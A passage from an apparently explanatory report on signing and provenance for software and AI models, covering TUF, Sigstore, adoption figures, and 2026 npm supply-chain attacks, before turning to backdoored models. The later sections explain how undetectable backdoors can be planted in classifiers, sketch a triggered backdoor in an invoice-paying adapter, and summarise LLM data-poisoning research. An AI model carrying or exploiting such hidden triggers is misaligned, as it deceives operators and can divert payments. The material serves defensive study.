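The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, organises permission by role. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* requires four roles, each of which signs its own file:

- root lists the keys that may act in each role, and how many of them must sign
- targets lists the released files and their digests
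- snapshot records which versions of the lists belong together
- timestamp points to the newest snapshot, and its file expires quickly

The targets role can delegate part of its signing duty to another party. The accounting firm could let its machine-learning team sign only adapter.safetensors. If that team's key signed a new tools.json, the signature would be valid, but TUF software would reject the file because the delegation does not cover it.

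### Two signatures out of three

The Update Framework (TUF) uses a signature threshold, the number of keys that must sign a role's file, to limit the damage when somebody steals a key. Suppose the accounting firm gives targets keys to a release engineer, a security reviewer and a product manager, and requires signatures from any two of them. The verifier checks that at least two different keys on the list have made valid signatures over the same file.

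| Signatures that arrive with the release | Valid keys counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and reviewer | 2 | Accept |
| Engineer, twice | 1 | Reject |
| Engineer and a stranger | 1 | Reject |
| Engineer on this release, reviewer on last month's | 1 | Reject |
| Reviewer and manager, after the engineer loses her key | 2 | Accept |

If a thief obtains each key in a given year with probability *p*, and the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least two is

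3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 1% this comes to 0.0298%, or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key. The rule also allows for one person's absence. If each person is available on 90% of days, at least two of the three are available on 97.2% of days, compared with 72.9% for a rule that needs all three.

The weak assumption is that the keys are independent. If all three sit in one cloud account, a thief who gets into it has all three, and the chance is back to one in a hundred. Software counts keys and cannot detect whether one person holds two of them. The firm also has to make sure the second signer looks at the release before signing, because a reviewer who signs whatever the engineer sends protects against a stolen key but not against a mistake.

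### Which artefact the permission covers

Model publishers often sign one artefact while their users run another. Many people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the quantiser is usually a third party. The developer's signature covers the original weights, and the quantised file has a different digest. The quantiser can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who made it. A dishonest quantiser could validly sign a copy with a back door, and no signature links the quantised copy to the developer.

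An operator who trusts the developer still needs to decide separately whether to trust the quantiser. The original model's name in the file's title does not help with that decision, because the developer's signature on the original does not authorise the quantised copy.

Permissions can also be wider than intended. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reported that any organisation member with write access on Hugging Face could change every model the organisation owned. An allowlist entry for the whole organisation would then cover a junior researcher's change to the flagship model.

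A permission may be limited to one distribution channel, but an ordinary signature does not record that limit. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes a package that a build job signs through Sigstore and someone uploads to two registries, where its signature is identical. To limit its trial version to a test registry, the accounting firm would have to write the restriction into the signed statement, and the operator would have to check it.

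### When the permission applied

A signature stays the same when the signer's authority changes, so the verifier needs to know when the signing happened. For example, if an employee who was authorised to sign in May left the firm in June, a signature they made in May is still legitimate.

With PGP, the date in a signature comes from the signer's own computer. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined signatures whose keys had since expired. On Maven Central, the main Java registry, 16.8% of these signatures were dated after the key expired. Those signers were probably careless rather than dishonest, since a thief with an old key would set the clock back. In keyless signing, the log supplies the time, so the signer cannot backdate a signature alone.

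Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen key remains useful. If the owner notices a theft, they can revoke the key, but the operator must then decide whether to accept its earlier signatures. Suppose a thief copies the firm's long-lived key on 10 June and the firm finds out on the 14th. Without trustworthy signing times, the operator must reject everything the key has ever signed to be safe. That includes the good release from May, which the firm must sign again with a new key. If a log has recorded the times, the operator can keep accepting signatures from before 10 June.

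In *The OCUDU dApp Platform*, O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko (2026) apply the stricter rule to software that runs signed AI applications inside 5G base stations: revoking a key invalidates every signature made with it. The operator keeps a policy file containing the trusted vendor keys, the revoked keys and an epoch number that increases with each key rotation. The base station's own configuration sets a minimum epoch, so an intruder cannot undo a revocation by restoring an older policy file. The policy file itself is unsigned and, as O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge, relies on the machine's file permissions for protection.

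TUF's root role handles key rotation through signed root files. Each new file must carry enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones, so a verifier who last checked two years ago can go through the files in order and arrive at the current keys. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, likewise makes the root role responsible for distributing and revoking every role's keys.

Neither expiry nor revocation protects against an old release that the right team signed with a key that is still good. The faulty invoice-agent described earlier could release payments without approval. The firm publishes a fix, but an attacker who controls the download site keeps serving the faulty version. Its signature is valid and the signer had authority. The Update Framework calls this a rollback attack.

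A verifier can reject an old, faulty release that still has a valid signature if the signature also covers a sequence number. In the OCUDU platform, the vendor signs the manifest together with a sequence number, and the operator's policy sets the lowest number accepted for each package. If the faulty invoice-agent were number 14 and the fix number 15, the operator would set the minimum to 15 and the verifier would reject number 14. An attacker could not relabel the faulty version as 16 without the firm's key.

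The floor works only if somebody raises it. A verifier can instead store the highest number it has accepted, but a newly installed machine has no stored number and may accept number 14 as its first release. Storing the number also allows what TUF calls a fast-forward attack. An attacker who can sign, even briefly, issues a release with a huge version number, and the verifier then rejects every genuine update as too old.

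An attacker can also withhold updates, so that the operator never hears of number 15. TUF counters this with a timestamp file that expires quickly. In an early draft of the TUF client, which Nmap hosts, the update stops with an error once the file has expired. The publisher therefore has to keep signing new timestamps even when there is nothing to release. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this heartbeat by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. For invoice-agent, it is probably worth the trouble if the operator installs updates automatically, and less so if a person reads the firm's release notes every month.

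### How often there is a signature to check

None of these rules can be applied to an unsigned artefact, and most AI models on public sites had no signature when researchers last counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits (recorded changes) in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues then measured four registries over the whole of 2023:

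| Registry and item | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central, package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub, container image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI, package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face, commits | about 0.06% | 23.9% |

The Hugging Face row represents 1,240 signed commits out of 2.02 million, and the site marked 296 of the signed commits as verified. Each commit signature covers only one change, and unsigned changes may come before and after it. The count also predates OMS, so it includes no manifest signatures of the kind NVIDIA and IBM now publish. It is the newest of these Hugging Face figures but is nearly three years old.

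Counts from 2025 and 2026 cover source code and packages. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33.27% of commits in a set of popular projects, but on only 9.65% of those that human users pushed themselves. GitHub signs the commits that people make on its website, so much of the larger figure comes from commits signed with GitHub's key rather than the developers' keys. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. Nearly all of these signatures used PGP, and 0.02% used the kind of certificate that Sigstore issues.

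*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, across npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry). Santos-Grueiro found much higher rates on npm, with keyless-signed provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The two results are compatible because his samples include only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, while most registries contain many packages that have not been updated for years.

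Maven Central requires signatures, which probably explains its 97.1%. Docker Hub's signatures were all valid because its signing tool will not upload a bad one. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no evidence that well-known attacks or new government standards made developers sign more, but developers who had signed once tended to continue.

Low adoption of model signing weakens signature checks even for operators who run them. An operator who rejected every unsigned model would lose access to almost all the models on Hugging Face, so most operators accept unsigned models, and an attacker can avoid the check by not signing. Operators can require signatures only from publishers known to sign everything. For example, a missing signature on a model from NVIDIA's catalogue should count as a failure.

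### Watching for signatures that the signer did not make

A thief who gets into the release team's account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign a bundle as the team. The operator then sees the expected identity and a proper log entry. The release team is better able to detect this because it knows what it signed. If the log lists six signatures under its identity in June and the team made only five, someone else made one of them.

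According to Sigstore, one purpose of the log is to help a company notice a rogue insider who releases models as if the company had signed them. The log accepts the insider's entry like any other, so this protection works only if the company reads the log and warns its users. The operator can reasonably ask the accounting firm whether anyone watches the log and how quickly the firm would warn users.

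Waiting before installing a release gives the signer time to notice if it was unauthorised. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them. A maintainer watching only the log would have missed all 41 because none had a keyless signature, so signers also have to watch the registry. The delay applies to urgent security fixes too.

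Public logs can also expose sensitive information. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* notes that attackers have used the public logs of website certificates to find new sites and target them. A firm that signs an unreleased model through the public log may similarly reveal the project's existence and the e-mail address of the person who signed.

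### Recorded authority and actual authorisation

An identity has recorded authority if it is on the verifier's list for this artefact at this time. The signing was actually authorised if the rightful holder of that identity meant to sign. Software can check the list but not the holder's intention, so if someone else uses a release manager's unlocked laptop to sign a bundle, the result is the same as if she had signed it herself.

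For example, on 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library, published two malicious versions. One of them, 0.30.4, followed a genuine 0.30.3. Versions 0.30.3 and 0.30.4 named the same account and neither had provenance, so a rule that compared accounts or provenance could not distinguish them. The attacker had changed the account's e-mail address, so a rule that also compared addresses would have caught both malicious versions, but a future attacker can avoid that check by leaving the address unchanged.

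A verifier can also reject a release from an authorised publisher. The installer pnpm has an optional policy that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix for an old version by hand and without provenance. The maintainer was entitled to do so, but under the policy pnpm refuses the fix as a possible takeover. This one release caused 14 of the 16 installation failures that Santos-Grueiro found among the 1,000 most popular npm packages.

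The same policy caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding evidence. In 13 cases, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because the policy makes the any-identity mistake again: it checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. Requiring the project's registered repository would close that gap, but attackers have also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishers, where every name was the expected one.

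A verifier can get better evidence of the holder's intention by requiring an act that is hard to perform by accident or with one stolen credential. The two-of-three rule does this, and so does npm's staged publishing, in which a release waits until someone approves it with a second factor. Since version 11.5.0, pnpm's policy has ranked such releases above those from a trusted publisher. An attacker who holds both the account and the second factor can still create the approval record.

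## How have malicious releases come to carry valid signatures?

In 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid signatures and accurate provenance, unlike the 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study, which had no keyless signatures. The attackers got their own code into a project's real build pipeline, or took over the account of someone who controlled it, and used the pipeline's identity to sign the result, so they didn't have to break any cryptography or forge a certificate.

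Three such attacks and one related flaw are well documented. All four involve npm's trusted-publisher settings, which record signer authority (test A). Datadog Security Labs describes these settings as a policy on who may publish what and from where. The container image of a bundle like invoice-agent would probably contain many npm packages, so these cases matter to its operator. Two of them also affected packages written for AI systems.

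### TanStack: outside code in the release job

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, someone published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. One of the packages, react-router, normally gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket (*Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, Infosecurity Magazine). Installing an affected version ran a worm that collected access keys for cloud services, GitHub and remote servers, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of those too.

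TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the project published the same day, describes how the attacker combined three weaknesses:

1. An automated job that measured the size of proposed changes ran code from outside contributors, with access to some of the project's own resources.
2. Those resources included a cache, a store of downloaded components that later jobs reuse to save time. The attacker's code left altered components there.
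3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered components, and they took the identity token that lets the job publish to npm.

The person who wrote the size-measuring job had seen the danger and given outside code read-only permissions, but that setting did not cover the cache. Nobody stole an npm password or token or edited the release workflow. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the malicious code made the project's tests fail first. TanStack considers this lucky, since an attacker whose code passed the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

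These releases pass the test for signature validity (test V). OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that npm accepted them under TanStack's genuine trusted-publisher setting. Their provenance gave the correct repository, workflow and branch, so they had recorded authority, although no maintainer had meant to release them. They fail the test for content validity (test C) under any requirement that rules out stealing the user's keys.

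TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. The maintainers had to wait for npm's staff to withdraw most of the packages, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw packages that others depend on. They also criticised trusted publishing for having no review of individual releases. Once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the workflow can publish.

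The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, which develops language models. Socket's list includes version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the company's Python package, and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which developers use to check language model output. The worm also led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders had stayed within its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

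### Was it Level 3 provenance?

Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, wrote on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and several others reported the same. Level 3 requires a platform to isolate builds from one another. If the packages had really reached Level 3, SLSA's strongest protection for builds would have failed against the kind of attack it was designed to stop.

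SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the build level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated. The attacker did three things that a Level 3 platform must prevent: put false entries in a cache that another build used, read the platform's secrets, and affected the environment of a later build.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but TanStack's account of the shared cache supports SLSA's reply. SLSA's claim that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack is also reasonable for this route, though it assumes that the platform actually meets the Level 3 requirements. SLSA concedes that Level 3 does not cover the unsafe setting that let outsiders' code run. A project on GitHub currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own, so the verifier has to trust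 whoever controls that workflow.

Checking the signature would not have settled the disagreement, because the level is a property of the build platform and a verifier has to find out separately whether the platform meets it. An operator who relied on the early reports would have assumed isolation that did not exist. There was little dispute about the main lesson, since StepSecurity itself warned that a compromised build step can produce a malicious package with a valid attestation.

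### keyv: a hijacked maintainer account

keyv is a library for storing and retrieving data, with about 127 million downloads a week. On 4 August 2026 someone took over its maintainer's GitHub account. According to Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker started adding malicious files to the repository at 9:00 UTC and published an infected version of keyv soon afterwards. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) identifies it as version 6.0.0 and confirms that it went through the project's build service and came out with valid, signed provenance.

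Here the malicious code was in the source, whereas at TanStack the source was clean and the build was compromised. The build packaged the code correctly, so Level 3 isolation would have made no difference. V passes and C fails, as before. The releases had recorded authority because they came from the expected account, repository and workflow, but the account's rightful holder had not made them. Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack on the AsyncAPI project's packages in July, in which genuine release workflows signed packages built from unauthorised changes.

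Published counts of the damage range from about ten to more than 2,200, mainly because people counted different things:

- Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) reports 11 malicious releases among the packages belonging to keyv's maintainer. At 11:16 UTC, eight of them were still the versions that users would get by default.
- Wiz counted every package the worm had reached and found over 400.
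- CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, counted versions and found over 1,300.

HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* lists 434 packages and 1,381 versions, or about three versions per package, so Wiz and the Singapore agency are probably describing the same event. A commentary in SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* refers to more than 1,280 packages, but that figure appears to be a count of versions mislabelled as packages. The highest figure comes from Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack*, which says some trackers had passed 2,200 "packages and artifacts", a mixed category. The totals also depend on when each count was made, because the worm was still publishing while npm was removing packages. Corgea concluded that there was no settled final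 total.

The figure of two billion monthly downloads, which several of these sources repeat, describes how popular the affected packages normally are. Because the malicious versions were new, far fewer people will have installed them.

The evidence supports valid provenance for the first releases, but it is unclear whether the several hundred packages infected later also carried it. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the worm spread with stolen npm credentials. An upload made directly with a stolen npm token bypasses the build service, so it would normally have no provenance. If most of the later packages spread that way, a verifier who required provenance would have rejected them but accepted keyv 6.0.0. However, the worm also ran on build machines, where it may have found signing identities to use.

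### dforge-mcp: a tool server for AI agents

dforge-mcp is a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside functions. On 9 September 2026, someone used its maintainer's account for 105 minutes, according to a report by the security firm CloudSEK that Infosecurity Magazine covered. The attacker could already change the project's main branch. CloudSEK could not establish how, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine.

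The attacker rewrote the release workflow to publish without human involvement. The first malicious version, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The second, 0.2.21, worked and stayed the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. It had valid provenance and would have passed npm's command for checking signatures.

The malicious code was a single line in a 99 KB file, and it led in stages to a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The code ran when somebody started the tool server, whereas the TanStack and keyv malware ran during installation, so turning off installation scripts, which TanStack's advisory suggested as a temporary measure, would not have helped. Users who installed 0.2.21 but never started it were unaffected, and CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

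The verdicts match those for keyv. CloudSEK sums up the attack as a series of authorised actions taken with a stolen key, where "authorised" can only mean recorded authority.

dforge-mcp also got much less attention than the other two packages. Researchers described the TanStack attack in public within about half an hour, and OSV listed keyv 6.0.0 on the day of its release. CloudSEK published its report on dforge-mcp 11 days after the attack, and at that point neither OSV, GitHub's database nor the maintainer had issued a warning. An operator who relied on those databases to flag bad packages would have heard nothing about it. Small tool servers with few users may often be in this position.

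### npm Trusted Publishing: permission tied to a name

In the three attacks, npm's record of who could publish was correct, and the attacker got hold of an identity it listed. Researchers at Bloom Security found a fault in the record itself, described in Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. npm stored the permitted repository by its GitHub name, which can pass to a different owner.

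Suppose the accounting firm publishes an npm package from a GitHub account called invoicefirm, then renames the account ledgerfirm. npm's record still allows publishing from the repository under the old name. If a stranger registers invoicefirm and creates a repository with the same name as before, npm would treat it as the firm's and accept new versions of the package from it. The stranger can do this without stealing a password, and the firm may have forgotten that the record exists.

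GitHub also gives each repository and owner a number that stays the same when the name changes. The identity token that npm received already contained both numbers, but npm did not check them.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that an outsider could have taken over in this way. Most are minor, and together they have a little over a million downloads a month. GitHub stops others from reusing some widely used names after their owners give them up, and Bloom says it left those out of its count. The researchers tested the whole attack on their own package and repositories, and the resulting release had a valid provenance attestation. It is unknown whether anyone else used the flaw.

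Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a change on 2 October. A new permission now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also applies to projects that had already published under the old system, and many of the exposed packages may belong to such projects. Bloom says that npm's equivalent arrangement with GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

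Help Net Security suggests that users check whether a package's provenance names the expected repository. This works if they look up the project's current repository. If they pinned the name from earlier releases, the repository of a stranger who has taken over that name would also match. Signature validity therefore passes in Bloom's test. Signer authority passes on npm's record, even though the package's owner never gave the new holder of the name permission. There is no verdict on content validity, because no malicious release is known.

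### Is provenance useless?

The SC Media commentary argues that keyv's provenance worked perfectly and the attack succeeded anyway. It says people adopted provenance as a record of who had handled a package, then began treating it as evidence of good intentions. In early May, before the TanStack attack, the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland similarly said that provenance can establish that a package came from the claimed source, but not that the person publishing it was in control of their own actions. Its main example, the March axios attack, fits less well than the later cases because at least one of the two malicious axios versions had no provenance.

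Both are right that provenance did not protect people who installed these packages straight away. That does not make it useless.

The dforge-mcp malware deleted itself from the disk as it ran, but the attacker could not remove the attestation from Sigstore's public log, so investigators still have a record that names the attacker's commit. A commit's author name is much easier to fake, because Git accepts whatever name a person types. The commit that began the TanStack attack listed its author as "claude", with an invented address, and TanStack had to point out that Anthropic's model was not involved.

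Verifiers could also have used warning signs in the provenance. In June an attacker published a worm in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages without changing the main branch. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, Proulx (2026) found that the provenance correctly recorded the throwaway branch the packages came from, but nobody checked it. A rule that accepted any version tag but only familiar branches would probably have rejected the packages.

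All the details in TanStack's provenance were as expected, so a stricter comparison would not have helped. But both workflow runs that published the packages failed. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. Standard verification tools do not check whether the run failed, and an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not trigger the alert.

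Provenance also blocks a simpler attack. Someone who uploads an impostor package from their own computer cannot get an attestation that names the genuine repository. The attackers in May, August and September had to break into real projects to get one. They managed this several times in a few months, so the barrier is not very high, but impersonation would be easier without it.

Most of these benefits depend on somebody having time to look at the evidence. An operator who made new packages wait a day before installation, but exempted those with valid provenance, would have been less safe than one who made every package wait, because the exemption would have immediately admitted the malicious releases of TanStack, keyv and dforge-mcp.

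### What would have stopped each release

Applying the one-day wait to every package would have kept most operators from installing the malicious TanStack and keyv releases, because researchers exposed both within hours. StepSecurity found the TanStack attack with an automated tool that analyses new packages, so its discovery did not depend on other users falling victim first. The wait would probably have worked for dforge-mcp too, since another version replaced the malicious one in under 36 minutes. It would do little against a quiet takeover of an abandoned repository name, which might go unnoticed for weeks.

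Whether other controls work depends on where the malicious code entered. SLSA suggests having independent parties rebuild a package from its source on their own machines. For TanStack, a rebuild would have produced a clean package, and if the build was exactly repeatable, comparing that package with the published one would have exposed the attack. Rebuilding keyv or dforge-mcp would have reproduced the malware, because it was in the source.

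Requiring a second person to review source changes could have stopped the malicious keyv and dforge-mcp releases, provided that each project had a second person and the hijacked account could not turn the requirement off. It would not have stopped the TanStack releases, whose malicious code never became part of the main source.

npm's staged publishing, with its second-factor approval, applies to all three attacks. It is strongest against a stolen account whose thief does not have the second factor. TanStack's maintainers would have had to notice something odd about releases that appeared just after they had accepted a genuine fix. Two new versions of 42 packages within six minutes would probably have looked wrong, but a single extra version might not have.

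| Case | V: signature validity | A: signer authority | C: content validity | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | Passes | Passes on npm's record, but no maintainer approved the releases | Fails | Isolation between builds, with the signing identity out of the build's reach |
| keyv 6.0.0, 4 August | Passes | Passes on npm's record, but the account's holder did not make the release | Fails | Approval of each release with a second factor that the attacker lacked |
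| dforge-mcp 0.2.21, 9 September | Passes | Passes on npm's record, but someone else was using the maintainer's account | Fails | Approval with a second factor, or a second person's review of changes to the release workflow |
| npm Trusted Publishing flaw, public in October | Passes in Bloom's test | Passes on npm's record, but the package's owner never permitted the new holder of the name | No malicious release known | A check of the repository's permanent number |

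## Why can an authorised signer still sign wrong or harmful content?

In 2020 SolarWinds, which makes network management software, sent its customers an update containing a backdoor. Intruders had inserted the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the update with its own key and released it as usual. Signature validity (V) and signer authority (A) therefore both held, but content validity (C) failed.

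The hijackers of 2026 used a publisher's identity to release something the publisher had never approved. At SolarWinds, authorised staff released the update intentionally but did not know what was in it. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, says the altered libraries went unnoticed for months partly because their signatures were valid. Pearcy writes for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and so has an interest in saying that signing is not enough. The case supports that claim, because a customer who pinned the right signer and compared every digest would still have installed the backdoor.

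### Four causes

SolarWinds is an example of tampering before signing. An authorised signer can also make an honest mistake, act dishonestly, or sign a claim that is true at the time but later becomes false. In all four cases the signature is valid and the signer is authorised, so a signature check cannot distinguish between them, but the operator should respond to each differently.

An authorised signer can sign harmful content by mistake, even when there is no attacker. The faulty invoice-agent, for example, had a permission file that let it release payments. Errors in weights can be much harder to see. Suppose a record-keeping accident gave every training invoice from one large supplier the label "matched". The adapter might learn to mark that supplier's invoices as matched regardless of their contents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise notes that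 a non-malicious failure in the pipeline can produce a model that behaves normally in most cases but differently under specific conditions, much as if someone had planted a backdoor.

Tampering can happen at any stage before signing. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, which shortens the period of exposure but cannot eliminate it, because the training data exists before there is a model to sign.

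A dishonest insider may sign content they know is bad. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise several systems, such as the one that makes the model and the one that issues signing certificates. An insider may already have legitimate access to both. The signature is still useful afterwards because it ties the release to an identity that the firm can investigate.

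A signed claim goes out of date when the circumstances it describes change. The accounting firm might sign a statement in March that its adapter matched 95% of test invoices. In July, many suppliers switch to a new electronic format, and the rate falls to 80%. The statement was honest when signed and every digest is unchanged, but the 95% figure is out of date. According to CoSAI, an attestation gives the producer's evaluation at the time of signing, so the operator has to judge how long such a claim stays useful.

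An operator who learns that a claim is no longer true also needs to know whether it was ever true. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes rules for releases made of several related files, including that a revocation must distinguish a release that was once valid from one that never met its requirements. If invoice-agent's match rate fell in July, the payments it drafted in April are probably fine, but if the adapter was faulty from the start, someone has to review them all.

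### Valid for what?

Content validity is defined only relative to a stated requirement, and the same bytes can meet one requirement and fail another. An adapter that matches 95% of English invoices may match only 60% of Polish ones, and a publisher who just labels it "validated" has not said which language anyone tested.

What a sensible requirement looks like depends on the artefact. These examples are for invoice-agent, with a skill added:

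| Artefact | A requirement that someone could check | How a properly signed copy might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Match at least 95% of the invoices in a named test set | The training data had only last year's formats |
| Skill | The scripts do what the instruction file describes and nothing more | One script also uploads the invoices to an outside address |
| System prompt | Tell the agent to pay only the account on the supplier's record | The wording lets the agent use the account printed on the invoice |
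| Permission file | Allow only reading purchase orders and drafting payments | The file also allows releasing payments |
| Evaluation result | The score is what the named test gave for the weights with the named digest | Somebody ran the test on an earlier version |

The permission file is the easiest to check because a person can read the whole list and compare it with the requirement. Checking a skill's scripts takes more expertise and time, particularly if they download further code when they run. A reader can judge the wording of a prompt but not its full effect, which depends on how the model responds. An accurate evaluation result can still be of little use to an operator, for instance one whose invoices are in Polish.

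The requirement for weights in the table concerns a test set, so running the test shows whether they meet it. An operator usually wants more, such as an agent that never drafts a payment to the wrong account, whatever the invoice says. That requirement covers every possible invoice, and a test can only sample them. A test can therefore miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a string of 16 random lower-case letters and digits, there would be about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities, and trying a million of them every second would take about 250 billion years. A backdoored adapter could score 95% on the test set and still make the agent pay a thief whenever the string appeared in the reference field.

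### Why inspecting the weights does not settle it

An adapter consists of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a readable rule such as "pay this account". Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no practical program can tell backdoored weights from clean ones if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

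Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a model that answers yes or no to each application. The bank tests the classifier on cases it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, with which it can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the answer becomes yes. A backdoor of this kind consists of two procedures:

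- Backdoor(data) → a classifier and a key
- Activate(application, key) → a nearly identical application that gets the opposite answer

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

A dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. The trainer builds a copy of Verify and a public key into the model, which then treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the added component overrides the normal answer. Only the holder of the private key can prepare such an input, so nobody else can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute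 but infeasible to reverse. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component, so someone who examined the network's structure might notice it.

Another construction survives full inspection of the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One type computes

answer(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here x is the application written as numbers, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of them. An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ at random and then fits the wᵢ to the data, whereas a dishonest one draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by about half a cycle in every term. A cosine changes sign when shifted by half a cycle, so the whole sum changes sign and a no becomes a yes.

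To detect this, an auditor would have to tell the rigged numbers from properly generated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar construction, for networks that use a different function in place of the cosine, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

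In this construction the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and rigs only the random numbers. A signed provenance record could therefore correctly identify the code, dataset and machine even if the model had a backdoor. A buyer who wanted proof of honest training would have to supply the random numbers or verify how the trainer drew them.

The result concerns classifiers and is not a proof about large language models such as the one under invoice-agent. It rests on unproven assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor that full inspection cannot detect would survive further training. Anyone who sees an application before and after it is altered to trigger that backdoor can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The result does not show how common backdoors are. It rules out a general inspection that could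 clear any model from an untrusted trainer, but inspections that catch particular kinds of backdoor remain possible.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a large class of backdoors that a defender can analyse, those that an attacker installs only through the labels on training examples. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a recogniser the same way. An attacker cannot use this method to install a trigger condition that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

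The proof is less useful before deployment than after an attack, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an operator checking a new download has none. The proof also does not cover the backdoors constructed by Goldwasser and colleagues, which are inserted through the random numbers or the weights themselves.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can tamper with a model by planting documents there months before anyone signs the model. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

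Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. They also somewhat varied the amount of clean text and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

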